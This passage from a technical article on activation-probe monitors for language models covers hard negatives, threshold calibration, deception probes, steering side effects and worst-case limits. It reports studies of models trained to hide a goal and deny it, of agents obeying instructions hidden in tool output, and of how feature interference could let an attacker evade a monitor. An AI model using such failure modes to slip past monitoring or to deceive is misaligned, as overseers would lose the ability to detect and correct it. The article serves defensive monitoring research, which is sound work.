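The first step is therefore to measure how the probe's weights overlap with features that are active when the target is absent. Let g be the weight vector, and let x̄ⱼ be the average strength of feature j in a set of texts without the target. Leaving out any constant term, the average reading on those texts is

$$\sum_j \bar x_j\,(g\cdot w_j)$$

We can measure this total without a dictionary, because it is the average probe score on the texts. A dictionary helps show which features contribute most. Ranking entries by contribution makes more sense than ranking them by overlap alone, because an entry with a large overlap is harmless if it is never active in deployment. Features that tend to be active together deserve the most attention because their contributions add up. Negative contributions matter too. If three features with overlaps of −0.2 accompany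 the target, they lower its average reading to 0.4, and the probe misses most of those cases.

Some of these features may be surprising. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, which reflects a real relationship between concepts, from incidental interference, in which a model reuses dimensions for concepts that rarely occur together. If marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions, a probe for algebra might respond to texts about fish. Testers would probably not think to check for this without first listing the features that raise the probe's score.

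### Test on harmless text from the same topic

Hard negatives are inputs that lack the target property but closely resemble inputs that have it. Kramár and colleagues used them to test probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their hard negatives included questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts but 11.41% of the short hard negatives.

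Overlapping features would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. When Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts by reading them, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.09% of hard negatives. A classifier that reads text doesn't depend on the angle between a probe and its neighbours, so some of these prompts may be hard to judge. The percentages fit a test set of about 150 hard negatives, in which case the probe and the language model would differ by only about four in the number of prompts they flagged.

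The threshold also matters. Kramár and colleagues chose it on validation data with no hard negatives, and their weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A team that serves security professionals might need a different threshold.

Deception probes are a clearer example of how a monitor can score well even when its target is badly defined. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect whether a model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive while it produced simple factual statements. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the completed statement was true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading, but also flagged some completely honest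 responses.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with text that was false or described a lie but wasn't meant to deceive anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the examples of recital (such as the model playing an actor who recites a student's excuse), sarcasm and a game that asked for wrong answers. They flagged fewer than 36% of the examples in which the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other only 4%. The two probes differed in their training examples, so the choice of examples affects which harmless texts cause false alarms.

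The labels themselves may be part of the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions learns which instruction the model received, and the model may not have followed it. If both instructions are equally common, the label agrees with whether the model lied at a rate of

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

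where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, the agreement is 87.5%. A probe that perfectly detected the instruction would therefore be wrong about lying in one case out of eight, regardless of the feature geometry.

Probes can also learn to detect particular words. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes earlier probes for malicious inputs that scored above 98% on data like their training data, but had learned trigger words and failed to generalise. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* therefore recommends comparing every new probe with a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't reveal the answer.

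Some probes detect more than words. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement that the model should have known was false. They then tested the probes on models that they or other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. A classifier that saw only the text could not have done this.

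### Calibrate the threshold on deployment data

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor has a good alarm threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified statements by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

If the scores with and without falsification had followed normal curves with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 would have caught about 71% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The actual detection rate was much lower, which suggests that a small group of negatives had unusually high scores, as related features would produce. This comparison is rough because the test measured false alarms per turn but detection per trajectory. The probe also read one model's activations as that model processed another model's transcripts, so the result may not apply to a model that monitors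 its own activations.

Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a larger gap with an AI agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. These results come from one agent and a small test set, but they show why the threshold has to be checked on data from where the monitor will run.

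Calibration also needs enough independent examples. Suppose we collect m texts without the target property and set the threshold at their highest score. The true false-alarm rate can still exceed α, but the probability of this is at most (1−α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, we need

$$m\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

or 59 texts. A limit of 1% requires 299, and confirming the rate of 3 in a million that random directions predict would take about a million. Ten versions of one prompt don't count as ten independent texts. The guarantee also applies only to text like the calibration sample, so a sample of general chat can't support a claim about security forums.

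The false-alarm rate should be measured per item that a person has to review. Gao notes that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% per task if the agent makes ten independent attempts and any one of them can raise an alarm. The same problem arises in long texts if a monitor scores each token separately and uses the highest score. With random directions and independent errors, a rate of 3 in a million per token would cause a false alarm on about 93% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens.

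Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts when it averaged its scores over tokens, because the harmless text diluted the signal. When they used the highest value of a moving average instead, the probe missed 1.7% but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The angles between the features were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the probe combined its scores.

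A probe can still work after a model's geometry changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes kept their accuracy after further training rotated the model's representations. After a model update, it therefore makes more sense to retest and recalibrate a probe than to discard it because some angles have changed.

### Compare one direction with several

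A single direction can fail because the target concept has several forms. Suppose one kind of deception moves the activation to +1 along some axis, another moves it to −1, and honest text stays near 0. A single threshold on that axis can't catch both kinds without also flagging honest text. Two probes, or one that measures distance from zero, can catch both.

Natarajan and colleagues found signs of such variety in Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The probe trained with the original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement pair raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception raised it to 0.797. This figure is probably too high, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. But on one dataset the original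 probe scored 0.374, so it ranked honest responses above deceptive ones more often than not. It therefore seems unlikely that this model has one direction for all deception.

When they instead trained linear probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The information was therefore linearly readable within each dataset. The main difficulty was finding weights that also worked on other datasets, which is a reason to improve the training data before trying a more complicated probe.

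Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how well linear probes and three more flexible designs could detect when an agent was working on a hidden task. On most of the larger models, the four designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, the linear probes scored 0.89, simple neural networks scored 0.94, and two designs that combined information across tokens and layers scored 0.98. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set.

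At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probes also caught more hidden-task steps than language models that monitored the agent's actions. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than the Kimi K3 monitor did. They set each threshold on the same data they used to measure detection, so detection rates could be lower in deployment. They also say false positives remain a challenge.

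In the Google tests, much of the benefit of more complex probes came from handling long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, wrongly flagged 10.07% of the short hard negatives, little better than the linear probe's 11.41%. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 6.71%. They also had a language model judge the cases where this probe was uncertain. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

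No probe design solves the problem in general. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if bad behaviour depends on a trigger as unpredictable as a cryptographic function, no efficient probe can learn to recognise new triggers from examples. A nonlinear probe might memorise the training triggers, score perfectly on them, and still fail on new ones. This is a worst case, and simpler patterns may still be learnable, but it shows why even a flexible probe should be tested on new kinds of input.

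To compare probes fairly, we would train them all on the same examples, including hard negatives, and combine tokens in the same way. We could then compare one direction, a few directions and a small neural network at the same false-alarm rate. If all three flag the same harmless texts, the labels or the training data are a more likely cause of the errors than the shape of the probe. Changing the input may also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, asking the model to classify a text made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when the category names were meaningless.

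### Use the structure where it helps

Related features can also help a monitor detect a weak signal. Suppose the target in the first example has strength 0.4. With random interference, the reading exceeds 0.5 only 18% of the time. If three neighbours with overlaps of 0.1 are also active, the average reading rises to 0.7 and the probe catches 97% of these cases.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the neighbours occur without the target. Suppose the target occurs in one text in 10,000, and the neighbours accompany it 90% of the time but also appear in 1% of other texts. Then fewer than 1% of the texts with the neighbours would contain the target. The neighbours should therefore add to the evidence but not trigger an alarm alone, for example by reading them separately and requiring some signal from the target itself.

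Redundancy also makes it risky to monitor a single dictionary entry. Ivanov and colleagues describe earlier work on Gemma-2-2B in which researchers had to remove 2,538 SAE entries to change whether the model refused a request, and backup entries became active when others were suppressed. A monitor that reads a group of entries is less likely to miss a concept when one of them is inactive.

For a continuous variable such as temperature, reading a position along the curve can work better than reading one direction. Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1, and a probe points at one of them. The reading is only 6% lower for a value 20 degrees away, and it is the same on either side. We can recover the angle by reading two perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle. If interference in each direction had a standard deviation of 0.11, the typical error would be about 6 degrees everywhere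 on the circle.

A curve fitted to example prompts may not fit deployment text, so it needs the same tests as any other probe. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves help explain why steering with one dictionary entry is often unreliable, since moving the activation in a straight line can take it off the curve.

### Check side effects before steering

Some systems respond to an alarm by steering the model away from the detected behaviour. Adding a direction w with strength α changes the reading along another direction wⱼ at that layer by exactly α(w·wⱼ), where w·wⱼ is the overlap between the two directions. Later layers then process the altered activation, so the effect on behaviour is much harder to predict.

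*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared the cosine between the steering directions for two behaviours with how much steering one changed the other. Across 1,176 measurements in four language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.29. It fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes. The angle therefore weakly indicated whether steering one behaviour would strengthen or weaken the other, but gave almost no information about how large the change would be.

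This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that similarity is only weakly linked to side effects. When steering either of two behaviours affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of their pairs, which no symmetric measure of similarity can predict. A steering direction's low overlap with the direction for refusing harmful requests was also no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

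But the side effects weren't random. A single pattern, which made answers either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of their variation, so it is worth checking early whether steering changes the length and detail of answers. This check can't replace a broader test, because about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

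Ong and colleagues also developed a way to forecast side effects without steering the model. They learned from ordinary text how changes at one layer carry over to a later layer, then used linear probes to read the predicted result. The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged. These forecasts are useful for deciding what to test first, but too inaccurate to replace the test.

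The tests should cover more than the abilities the steering method was designed to protect. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on a set of maths problems still fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. In free-form answers, steering either towards or away from hallucination increased the average hallucination score, even though the same directions had worked on multiple-choice questions.

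### Why an early worst-case failure is not a typical error rate

Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably with any linear probe. They assumed every feature is either on or off, and required the probe to be right for every combination of up to that many active features.

A small example shows how such a failure occurs. Let a and b be perpendicular feature directions, and let the target direction be w = 0.8a + 0.6b. Consider three inputs without the target: one with both a and b active, one with only a, and one with nothing active. Averaging them with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% gives

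$$0.6(a+b)+0.2a+0.2\cdot 0=0.8a+0.6b=w$$

A linear probe's score for w is therefore the same weighted average of its scores for the three inputs. At least one of those inputs scores as high as w, so no threshold can separate w from all three. If only one feature can be active at a time, the input a + b never occurs and a linear probe can detect the target.

The limit depends on each feature's leverage, h. When we build a feature's direction from the other directions, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is h/(1−h). A feature with low leverage is easy to imitate with small amounts of many others, so it tends to fail when fewer features are active. As their uneven leverages suggest, all 40 trained matrices reached guaranteed failure earlier than their random controls, at 13 to 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer.

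Real probes may still work when 13 to 45 features are active, because the limit describes the worst feature in the dictionary, which might be a dead entry, and a combination of features that might never occur in text. At the number of active entries these SAEs normally use, nearly every feature in the random controls also fails the same condition. Yet the calculation at the start of this section gave only 3 errors in a million for random directions with 50 active features.

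Interference with a probe depends on which features are active. Among 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, activating the nine that overlap most with the probe would push its reading above 0.5, but activating 50 arbitrary ones almost never would. An attacker could deliberately exploit this interference, so low error rates on ordinary text are not evidence that a monitor is secure against attack.

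### Which links researchers have measured

Researchers have measured both that learned directions are not random and that monitors fail on related text, but mostly in different experiments. The claim that one causes the other is still largely an inference.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Learned dictionaries have less even geometry than random directions | Measured in all 40 matrices from five model families |
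| Probes raise more false alarms on harmless text that resembles the target | Measured for cyberattack and deception probes |
| Overlap with related features causes those false alarms | Inferred; poor labels, trigger words and ambiguous text could also cause them |
| Learned steering directions have side effects | Measured, with random directions as controls |
| Overlap predicts the size of those side effects | Measured, and the prediction is weak |
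| Uneven leverage brings worst-case failure earlier | Calculated for on-or-off features |
| Uneven leverage raises a monitor's everyday error rate | Inferred; no direct test |

An intervention could test the missing causal link, whether overlap between features causes a probe's false alarms. For hard negatives that set off the probe, researchers would identify the related features that contribute most to its score and remove those contributions from the activations. As a control, they would remove equally strong features that don't overlap with the probe. If overlap causes the errors, removing the related features should stop most of the false alarms, while the control should stop few. Retraining the probe on data that includes examples with the related features but without the target should then reduce false alarms on new texts from the same topic. If it doesn't, the target feature itself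 may be active in those texts, and the model's concept may be broader than the label the monitor is meant to detect.
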